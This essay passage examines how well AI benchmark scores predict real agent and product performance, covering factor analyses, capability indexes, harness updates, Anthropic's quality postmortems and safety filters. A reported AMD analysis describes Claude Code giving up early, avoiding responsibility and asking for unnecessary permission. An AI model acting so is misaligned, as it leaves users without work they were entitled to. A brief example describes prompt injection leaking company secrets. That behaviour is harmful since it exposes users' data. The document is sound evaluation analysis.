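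Difficulty doesn't explain this combination, since few freelance projects are as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. Length alone doesn't either, given the size of the proof. Like a contest problem, a theorem has a complete statement, so nobody has to guess what a client would like, and a computer can check the answer. A floor plan or a legal memo has none of these advantages, and it may also depend on facts in somebody's email. Low scores on professional tasks partly reflect strict grading and, on GDPx, a deliberate choice of tasks that models fail. But on the Remote Labor Index's ordinary paid projects, the best published system still fails about five in six.

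Contest success therefore seems to be a good sign of ability in one kind of work, where somebody can state the problem completely and check the result easily. Some of that work is valuable. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 human entrants in a four-hour AtCoder contest on planning a simulated production process. The agent used models from OpenAI and Google. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,300. A manufacturer could save far more than that with a better production plan.

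However, the contest organisers had already done part of the manufacturer's work. They had decided which machines and costs to include, described how these interact, and supplied a formula for scoring any plan. In a real factory, somebody has to work this out from staff who may disagree and records that may be wrong. An agent that could also write the problem statement would be worth much more to the factory, but AtCoder would not give it extra points. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) argues that human programmers are not obsolete yet, even though they have probably had their last realistic chance of winning such a contest.

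## Whether agent benchmarks add anything to a general score

Agent benchmarks cost far more to run than exams. If the models that do best on exams also do best on agent tasks, a buyer could choose a model using one general score, and a separate agent score would mostly repeat it. Some leading models rank in a different order on contest problems than on office tasks, but a few pairs of models are too few to show a general pattern, so researchers have compared scores across dozens or hundreds of models.

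### Correlation and factors in a small example

They start from a table with models as rows and tests as columns. The scores in this one are invented:

| Model | Released | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Agent test 1 | Agent test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 2024 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 2025 | 55 | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| D | 2025 | 60 | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
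| F | 2026 | 85 | 90 | 55 | 60 |

A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each exam has a rank correlation of 0.83 with each agent test because newer models do better on all the tests. But the exams and the agent tests rank models from the same year in opposite orders. For example, someone choosing between E and F would pick F based on the exams and E based on the agent tests.

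Real benchmarks agree about as closely. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of its benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises these figures. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

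Factor analysis tries to explain such a table with fewer quantities than it has columns. After rescaling each test to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it writes model i's score on test j as

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2}f_{i2} + \dots + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Each f is a factor, a hidden quantity that has a value for every model. The loading λ measures how strongly a test reflects that factor, and ε is the part of a test's score that it does not share with the other tests. When the factors are uncorrelated, the sum of a factor's squared loadings is its contribution to the common variance, the part of the spread in scores that the tests share.

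Two factors reproduce the invented table exactly. All four tests load 0.99 on the first, overall ability, which accounts for 98.5 percent of the common variance. The second accounts for the other 1.5 percent, with the exams loading +0.12 and the agent tests −0.12. E and F have the same overall ability, so they differ only on the second factor. Even when a general factor dominates, the remaining information can therefore still be useful to a buyer.

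### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. After Zhu removed sparsely tested models and benchmarks, the data covered 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Zhu labelled four benchmarks economic because they stand in for paid or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, tau²-bench and tau³-Banking. The other eight covered areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

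Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the size of each dimension in the data with what random numbers in a table of the same shape would produce. The sizes add up to 12, one for each benchmark. The largest dimension measured 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79, but the next measured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the data therefore supported one factor, with no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

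The study's headline figure, that one factor carries 74.5 percent of the common variance, comes from a different calculation. A single factor would carry 100 percent by definition, so Zhu extracted three and worked out the largest one's share from their sums of squared loadings:

$$\frac{7.79}{7.79+2.34+0.32} \approx 0.745$$

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' values on this factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. The drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 that the plan required, but its 95 percent interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so its true size is very uncertain. The date trend includes real progress, since newer models are usually better, but it is little help in choosing between models released in the same month.

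In a three-factor analysis with the date trend removed, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. This factor is hard to interpret as agent ability because AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, loaded 0.69 on it, more than either of the tau benchmarks. Terminal-Bench Hard, also an agent benchmark, loaded 0.82. Zhu originally planned to count it as economic but grouped it with scientific coding in the final analysis. Zhu discloses the change and treats the three-factor pattern as exploratory.

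No separate factor passed the rule, but this is also weak evidence that agent benchmarks add nothing. With 96 configurations, another factor had to explain about 13 percent of the total variance (1.57 out of 12) to pass. The factor that separates E from F in the invented table would have fallen well short of that.

How many abilities models appear to have clearly depends partly on the statistician's choices. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, analysed scores from an older leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning and language questions, none of them agent tasks. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance and correlated with model size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between question sets from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis kept five factors, compared with one in Zhu's data. When Kearns rescaled the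 scores to allow for their upper and lower limits, two factors of similar size, with 41 and 37 percent, replaced the dominant one. A similar rescaling in Zhu's study raised the largest factor's share to 91.8 percent, though the two analyses also differ in other ways.

### Predicting one benchmark from the other eleven

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict an economic benchmark better than a plain average does. For GDPval, the procedure was as follows:

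1. Remove the GDPval scores and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, estimate three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fit an equation that predicts GDPval from them.
3. Use the equation to predict GDPval for the fifth group, which played no part in the fitting.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then compare the predictions with the real scores.

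Zhu did the same with simpler predictors, including each model's average over the eleven benchmarks, and then repeated everything for the other three economic benchmarks. The measure of success is the explained variance,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i-\hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

where ẑ is the predicted score and z̄ the average score. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average for every model gives 0.

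| Information used for the prediction | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.459 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Largest factor alone | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model, such as its size | 0.800 |

Using three factors instead of the average removed about a sixth of the unexplained variance. The 95 percent interval for the improvement excluded zero for the four benchmarks together and for each one separately except tau²-bench. But the average improvement was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, so a single average loses some information about models in general, not only about economic work.

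The result also depends on the prediction method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. With random forests and gradient boosting, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, the plain average predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the three factors did. These methods were less accurate overall, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them, so the linear result is stronger evidence. Still, the plan had not specified which method would decide the matter.

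The poor result for the largest factor alone is odd, since that factor supposedly dominates the scores. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determines its direction and that its estimate can shift slightly from one computer to another. The plain average looks like the safer general score.

The eleven predictors included other agent benchmarks, which is a bigger problem for a buyer. The prediction for Terminal-Bench 2.1 could draw on Terminal-Bench Hard, and the one for tau³-Banking could draw on tau²-bench. The 0.771 therefore doesn't measure how well exams alone predict agent scores. Measuring that would require removing all the agent benchmarks at once and predicting them from the rest. Zhu acknowledges that withholding the whole economic group would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

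Even the better predictions had a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted gap between them has a typical error of about 0.6 (0.43 × √2), and leading models may well be closer together than that. GDPval was the easiest economic benchmark to predict, with an explained variance of 0.88, but on it Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of the largest shortfalls. A buyer who relied on the other benchmarks would have underrated Grok and overrated Gemini for this kind of work.

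### One set-up and no outside outcome

Artificial Analysis ran all the models in its own fixed evaluation set-up, so the data doesn't reflect differences between products. Two coding agents built on the same model would have the same general score, even if one had much better tools. Changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. Exam scores might therefore have predicted agent scores less well if each model on the leaderboard had run in a different company's product, but Zhu's data can't be used to test this.

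The study also includes no outcome from outside the leaderboard, such as the share of an agent's work that clients accepted. Zhu calls the second test "predictive", but it only predicts one benchmark from others. This matters because a benchmark can be hard to predict when it is flawed. If a faulty grader failed a random third of correct solutions, the benchmark's scores would agree less with the rest of the leaderboard without adding any information about the models. Conversely, a benchmark that the others predict almost perfectly could still be a good guide to paid work, if that work requires general ability.

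Zhu proposes that benchmark builders run both tests on any new benchmark. On this view, a benchmark measures something distinct if it forms its own factor and if several factors predict it better than an average does. The tests are an easy way to check for repetition because they need only published scores and release dates, but they can't establish that the distinct part matters to anyone's work.

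### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Averages have a practical drawback, which is that every model must have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

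This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose α is 2 for two benchmarks, and model X scores 73 percent on the easier one and 27 percent on the harder one. The formula puts X half a unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and half a unit below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are one unit apart in difficulty. If model Y was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 73 percent, it is one unit more capable than X, and the formula predicts that it would score 95 percent on the easier one.

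The resulting scale predicted at least one agent measure well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60 percent of the models in METR's time-horizon data, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variance. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62 percent, and for SWE-bench Verified the predictions were worse than using the average for every model. The time-horizon result is probably the best evidence that a general score can stand in for an agent score. But the models were from 2025 or earlier, and their release dates were widely spread, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

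Ho and colleagues used a single number for simplicity, though they don't believe it fully describes a model, and then looked at where it failed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

Epoch AI now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says it includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, not those with Elo-style ratings, a rule that would exclude GDPval-AA.

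The differences that a single score misses follow a pattern. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* split the index's data into components. The largest accounted for about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The next, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tests of office work and computer use and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness".

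Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component is so large. Models may have one deep ability, so that any improvement helps with everything, or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers work on each one. The scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters to buyers. If the abilities are separate, a company that stopped investing in office work could release a model that improved on exams but not on spreadsheets, and buyers could not predict this from past correlations.

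Claude's pattern fits the second explanation somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on software engineering than their general index would suggest. A programming team that relied only on the general index would therefore have tended to underrate Claude. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index.

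Separate indexes for particular fields are one response, but choosing the weights is still a problem. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes an Engineering Index in which agentic coding and agentic knowledge work count for 15 percent each, and tests of knowledge, science and reasoning make up the other 70 percent. The index could therefore rise while an agent's ability to finish an engineering job stayed the same.

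### Occupations, labels and AI judges

If agent benchmarks are too expensive, cheap tests tailored to each occupation might replace them. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this idea with a suite called EconEvals. They had a language model play workers in 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and write at least 50 prompts for each. Ten models answered the prompts, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from an older model, o3-mini. Wan and colleagues estimate that the prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

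For a given occupation, the models' rankings on the cheap test and on GDPval had an average rank correlation of 0.67. Wan and colleagues also checked whether general benchmarks predicted GDPval just as well. Their own tests did at least as well in most cases, but only seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. This suggests that matching a test to the occupation helps, even when the test involves no agent.

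The comparison covers only ten models, so a rank correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation has a 95 percent interval from near zero to about 0.9. The average over 43 occupations is steadier, but it is based on the same ten models. They included GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already old when the study appeared in July 2026. EconEvals tests chatbots, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval is better for testing agents, tool use and finished documents.

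Rankings on EconEvals hardly changed from one kind of work to another. In a related set of 143 tests, each covering one work activity and built from real user requests, 37 had a clear leader, and on 35 of those it was the open model gpt-oss-120b. It may have been the best of the ten models at nearly everything, or the AI judge may have been biased toward its style of answer.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability their makers said they measured. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two labels describe nearly the same thing. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, the scoring method mattered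 more than the label. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI judge than if both were labeled as measuring the same ability.

Desai and colleagues tested only single responses, so their results don't apply directly to agents, but they do complicate any search for a separate agent ability. Agent benchmarks involve different work from exams, but they also use different graders, time limits and tools, which might partly explain any separate factor they formed. A cleaner experiment would be to give the same models the same office task as both a written question and an agent job, and grade both results the same way.

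Poor statistical reporting also makes disagreements between benchmarks harder to interpret. According to Zhu, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16.0 percent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Without these, a buyer who sees one model ahead on an exam and another ahead on an agent benchmark can't tell whether the models have different strengths or one of the leads is due to chance.

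## The tested configuration and the product customers use

A company can change a product after evaluators test it. On 4 March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Evaluators who tested the same models through the API and set the effort themselves would have seen no change. Their February scores still held for the models but no longer reflected the performance most Claude Code users got.

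### What differs in a customer's session

At least eight things can differ between a benchmark run and an ordinary session with a product.

| What differs | How it could change a customer's results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Worse on hard jobs if the default is below the tested setting | Good: scores at several settings on the same tasks |
| Default prompts | Better or worse | Some: companies have tested individual changes |
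| Tools and permissions | Better with useful extra tools; worse if the agent can't get permission for a necessary step | Some for tools, little for permissions |
| Usage limits | Worse if the allowance runs out during a job | Very little: tests at API prices have no such allowance |
| Model routing | Worse if a request goes to a weaker model or a faulty server | Some: counts of affected requests, but not of failed jobs |
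| The customer's own files | Worse if they are disorganised; better if they contain good instructions | Indirect, from benchmarks with large collections of files |
| Unclear requests | Worse, unless the agent asks what the customer meant | An experiment with GDPval's prompts |
| A person who can intervene | Better if the person catches mistakes; worse if they give wrong information | Mostly from tests with simulated users |

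The effort setting can change scores substantially on hard tasks. *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports figures Anthropic published in September 2026. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 30.9 percent at maximum effort and 11.5 percent at low effort. Maximum effort cost about 3.5 times as much, at $19 per task. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, moving Fable 5.1 from extra-high to maximum effort raised the cost by 46 percent and the score by only half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

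On small jobs, the effort setting may make no difference to the result. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, tested a mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort on a program with eight planted bugs and on ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, although high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the program. A customer with routine jobs may therefore lose nothing from a low default, but one with very hard jobs could lose more than half of the advertised performance.

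A customer's own prompts can make a product better or worse than the tested configuration. Anthropic wrote six customer-support prompts, each with one habit left over from prompting older models. According to @IT, cleaning up the prompts raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by an average of 5.3 percent and cut its costs by 14.6 percent. In another test, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 at its default effort with the cheaper Sonnet 5 at low effort and a better prompt. Accuracy on new support tickets rose from 78.6 to 90.5 percent at about a fifth of the cost. A well-tuned cheap configuration can evidently beat an expensive default, although the test used only 14 new tickets and Anthropic was promoting its own tuning tools.

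The evidence on tools is mixed, since Claude Opus 5 performed almost as well when Liu and Han removed its file-editing tools or its command line. They did not test what happens when a user refuses permission for a command. Usage limits are even harder to study from outside because companies change them. Schmalbach (2026) reports in *Codex Users Are Fleeing to Claude Code* that on 29 September OpenAI cut the allowance on its Pro 200 plan from 20 to 10 times that of the cheaper Plus plan. A job that finishes in a benchmark could stop halfway for a customer who is near the limit.

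The best evidence on how files and unclear requests affect performance comes from benchmarks that vary how much the agent is told. Models did worse on GDPval when OpenAI's researchers removed some context from the prompts, and even strong models missed details scattered across AA-Briefcase's thousands of files. Neither result is enough to estimate how much a particular customer's files would lower a score.

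A person who notices a misunderstanding can keep a task from failing, but most evaluators who include a user simulate one with a language model. Caban cites a study that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tau-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the simulator shifted the agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated customers understated the agents' performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The average mismatch was 11.7 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants acted as shoppers, so the study doesn't measure how much an engineer's supervision helps a coding agent.

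### Updates under the same model name

Companies update harnesses much more often than models. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted an average of 12.4 releases a week for Codex and 10 for Alibaba's harness, Qwen Code, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The harness counts apparently include test builds, because the researchers identified only 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases over about 29 weeks as stable. Qwen Code still had about one and a half stable releases a week, and it can install them without asking the user.

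The researchers ran 35 consecutive stable releases of Qwen Code with the same model to find out whether updates improve results. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The share of tasks solved did not rise significantly from the first release to the last, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Changes to the code that communicates with the model, or that decides what stays in its context, were the most likely to coincide with worse results. Every change to which the researchers traced a decline had passed the project's automated checks, which test whether the harness's code works but not how well a model performs in it.

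The study covers one harness and one fairly small open model. Its fifty tasks are too few to detect a change of a few points between neighbouring releases, although a steady improvement over 35 releases would have been easier to see. Each attempt also had a ten-minute limit, which may have hidden some improvement because later releases did more work per task and so were more likely to run out of time.

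### What went wrong with Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of drops in quality. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the servers and software that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code that also affected two related products.

| What happened | Dates | What users noticed | Who was affected |
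|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August 2025; fixed in stages from 4 to 18 September | Worse answers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of words | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
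| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Inconsistent quality | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Default effort fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| The harness kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
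| A new instruction told the model to be brief | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

None of the six involved a change to the model itself. In 2025, users noticed the problems first, but their early reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. By then the faults overlapped. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a bad session while others noticed nothing. On Google Cloud, which also sells access to Claude, the routing fault affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests.

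Claude Opus 4.1 had a real decline in quality that lasted 56.5 hours. Willison pointed out at the time, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that people often complain that a model has become worse and that these complaints are often unfounded.

Anthropic says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the faults. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. An average score would probably not reveal a rare fault. In a test with one request per question, a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer is wrong, and most benchmarks are too noisy to detect a change that small.

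The evaluations failed in different ways in 2026. In one case, Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. It had misjudged how much they would mind the loss in capability.

The fault that deleted Claude's reasoning was much harder to catch. The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but it kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude carried on working without a record of why it had made its earlier changes. An ordinary benchmark has no hour-long break in the middle of a task, so it would never trigger the fault. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The fault also prevented requests from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers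 used up their allowances faster than expected.

The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3 percent lower with the instruction in place.

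A large customer had meanwhile found signs of the decline in its own records. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. Cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic replied that this update affected only what users saw, and pointed to the lower default effort. The records were good evidence that something had changed, but an outsider can't isolate the cause without control over the settings.

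LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, during which some users assumed they were at fault. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every system prompt change on each model, and release riskier changes gradually. These measures address the failures of 2026 well, but they will do less to catch a fault that appears only under conditions nobody thought to test.

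### Tracking a product from outside

Benchmarks run through the API could have caught the faults of 2025, but not those of 2026, which did not affect the API. Detecting faults like the later ones requires ongoing tests of the product itself. MarginLab, an independent project, does this by running 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks a day in the latest release of Claude Code. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* traces the project to Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem.

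The tracker's weakness is its sample size. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points for a single day's result to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks, or four weeks. The instruction to be brief was in place for four days, long enough for about 200 tasks. If about half of the attempts pass, the threshold for that many is

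$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

or seven points, so a drop of 3 percent would have gone unnoticed. A tracker that runs each task without a break would also have missed the deleted reasoning. It is better suited to detecting a large fault, or a small one that lasts for weeks.

Changes tested on only some users would be even harder to detect. In August 2026, BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* relayed an unconfirmed report that Anthropic was running an experiment in certain versions of Claude Code, in which "high" effort supposedly worked like the old "low" for some users. The source is weak, but companies commonly test changes this way, and a tracker with one account would measure only one version.

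Customers also face outages. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a rise in failed requests on 27 November that affected the company's chat site, its API, Claude Code, and Cowork (its agent for office work). An evaluator can rerun the affected tasks later, but a customer with a deadline may not be able to wait.

### Blocked attempts and fallback models

Companies put safety filters on their products to block requests that might, for instance, help with hacking or biological weapons. Models also refuse some requests themselves. The Coding Agent Index includes security tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, so its results partly depend on these filters and refusals.

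If a provider's filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times and scores it zero only if every rerun is blocked. If the model itself declines and ends the attempt, the firm scores it zero without a rerun. Some products switch to a fallback model, often a less capable one, instead of stopping. The firm scores these attempts like any other, even though a different model finished them.

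The firm also publishes a blocked rate, which it describes as the most that refusals could have lowered a model's score. A rate of 2 percent would mean that refusals lowered the score by at most two points. This limit holds for blocked attempts but doesn't account for fallbacks. Suppose a product blocks no attempts but sends 10 percent of them to a weaker model, which solves 40 percent of those, while the main model would have solved 70 percent. The product's blocked rate is zero, but its score falls by three points (0.10 × 0.30).

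Rerunning blocked attempts can also make a product look more helpful than it is. Suppose a filter blocks a certain request at random four times out of five. With up to ten reruns, the request would get through about 91 percent of the time, because the chance of eleven blocks in a row is 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent. A customer who tried once would get through only 20 percent of the time. If the filter makes the same decision every time, the reruns make no difference.

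Filters may also have changed the order of the top models on GDPx, where Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch and GPT-6 Astra third. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that Astra took first place once SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three domains where filters sometimes intervened. Kan and colleagues say that filters lowered the overall scores of both models.

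The new ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because leaving out three domains also gives the others more weight. Astra was the best model at improving AI systems and at materials science, and both domains remained. Gemini 4 Carbon had led in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to its probably weaker filters, but it may also be good at biology. Only running the same models on the same tasks with the filters off would distinguish between the two explanations.

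Whether a refusal is a measurement error depends on what the score is meant to describe. If someone wants to know how much biology a model can do, a filter interferes with the measurement much as a crashed browser does. For someone buying the product, the refusal is a real result, because a security team, for example, gains nothing from an ability that the filter blocks. Kan and colleagues also argue that people underrate filters when they choose a model. In their tests, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was clearly the best available model for cybersecurity.

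Scoring a refusal as zero is still crude. A plausible wrong answer also scores zero and can do the customer far more harm, and the customer would want some refusals, such as when an agent declines to attack a live system. Leaving blocked attempts out of the average isn't a good solution either, since the blocked tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. Buyers would learn most from a score that counts blocked attempts as failures, published with the share of attempts that were blocked and the share that a fallback model finished.

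### Two arguments about moving from test to product

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, November 2026), by three Microsoft employees, makes a general argument against reading claims about a product into test results. The title refers to treating a test result as proof that a product is safe when the test measured something narrower. Palia, Gully and Brooks call the missing step evidence transfer, meaning an argument that a result from one configuration still holds for another. To make that argument, an evaluator has to list which components are the same and which have changed, explain how each change could affect the result, and decide which future changes would require a new test.

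A model's test results can make a product that uses it seem safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a model may do well on a test of prompt injection, where hidden text in a document is meant to take control of an agent, but an assistant that uses the model and has access to company email may still leak secrets. A model that fails the test may do no harm in a product whose access controls block the dangerous action.

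Palia and colleagues' position paper is about safety, and it uses twelve illustrative products but no new data. Most of its reasoning also applies to capability. One difference is that a single verified disaster can be enough reason to restrict a product, whereas a single failed job is weak evidence about an agent that usually succeeds.

The events of 2026 are a useful test of their proposal. A list of changed components would have included the lower default effort and the instruction to be brief, because Anthropic made both changes deliberately. It would also have included the new treatment of old reasoning, but as a harmless saving, because the engineers thought it happened only once per idle session. Evaluators could have used the list to see where to look in all three cases, but not to learn what was wrong.

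The proposal also leaves the evaluator to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test. Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction for weeks and thought it was safe. Repeating a full benchmark for every update would be expensive for a harness with one or two stable releases a week. Palia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their method leads to better decisions.

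In August 2026, Caban proposed a cut-off for the formula that multiplies the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If the result is 0.5 or less, Caban advises against using the score for an important deployment decision without independent validation. The rule cannot be used yet because the grading term is still missing.

The other two terms have problems as well. SWE-bench gets 0.59 for its tasks because better tests had changed 41 percent of a leaderboard. But that percentage doesn't measure how much information was lost, since a tiny correction can reorder most of a leaderboard when many systems have nearly equal scores. SWE-bench also gets a perfect 1.00 for its users because it doesn't simulate any. This is reasonable if the term covers only errors that a simulator introduces. But if the claim is about a product that people supervise and interrupt, testing without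 users differs from real use, and the formula doesn't count that difference.

Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation provides stronger evidence. Of those papers, 26 include no measure of how far graders agree beyond chance. That count somewhat overstates the neglect, because it includes SWE-bench, OSWorld and tau-bench, which are graded by an automated check and have no second grader to compare. Caban's most practical suggestion is to run the same set of at least 50 tasks with both simulated and real users and publish how closely the results agree.

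### What native harnesses leave out

Evaluators can reply that running native harnesses at default settings already tests something close to the product. On GDPx, each model ran in its developer's harness where possible, so Opus 5.5 used Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra used Codex and Gemini 4 Carbon used Google's Antigravity. Such a test includes the product's own prompts, tools and handling of long conversations. With enough tasks, a run of Claude Code at its defaults could have detected the lower effort and the instruction to be brief.

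Native harnesses do narrow the gap between the tested configuration and the product customers use, but a test described as using "default settings" may still change some of them. In its comparison of harnesses, Artificial Analysis mostly keeps each harness's defaults but runs both models at maximum effort. After the April 2026 repairs, Claude Code's default effort level was extra-high for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model. A customer who never changes the setting might get noticeably worse results on hard tasks than the test suggests.

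These tests also run without a customer, so nobody makes a vague request, refuses permission, interrupts a mistake or returns to the session after a break, and no monthly usage allowance runs out. Benchmark designers can imitate some conditions of real use. For example, according to Tamindir, GDPx's finance tasks make the agent find what it needs among thousands of files. But every agent gets the same files, and a company with less organized records should expect worse results.

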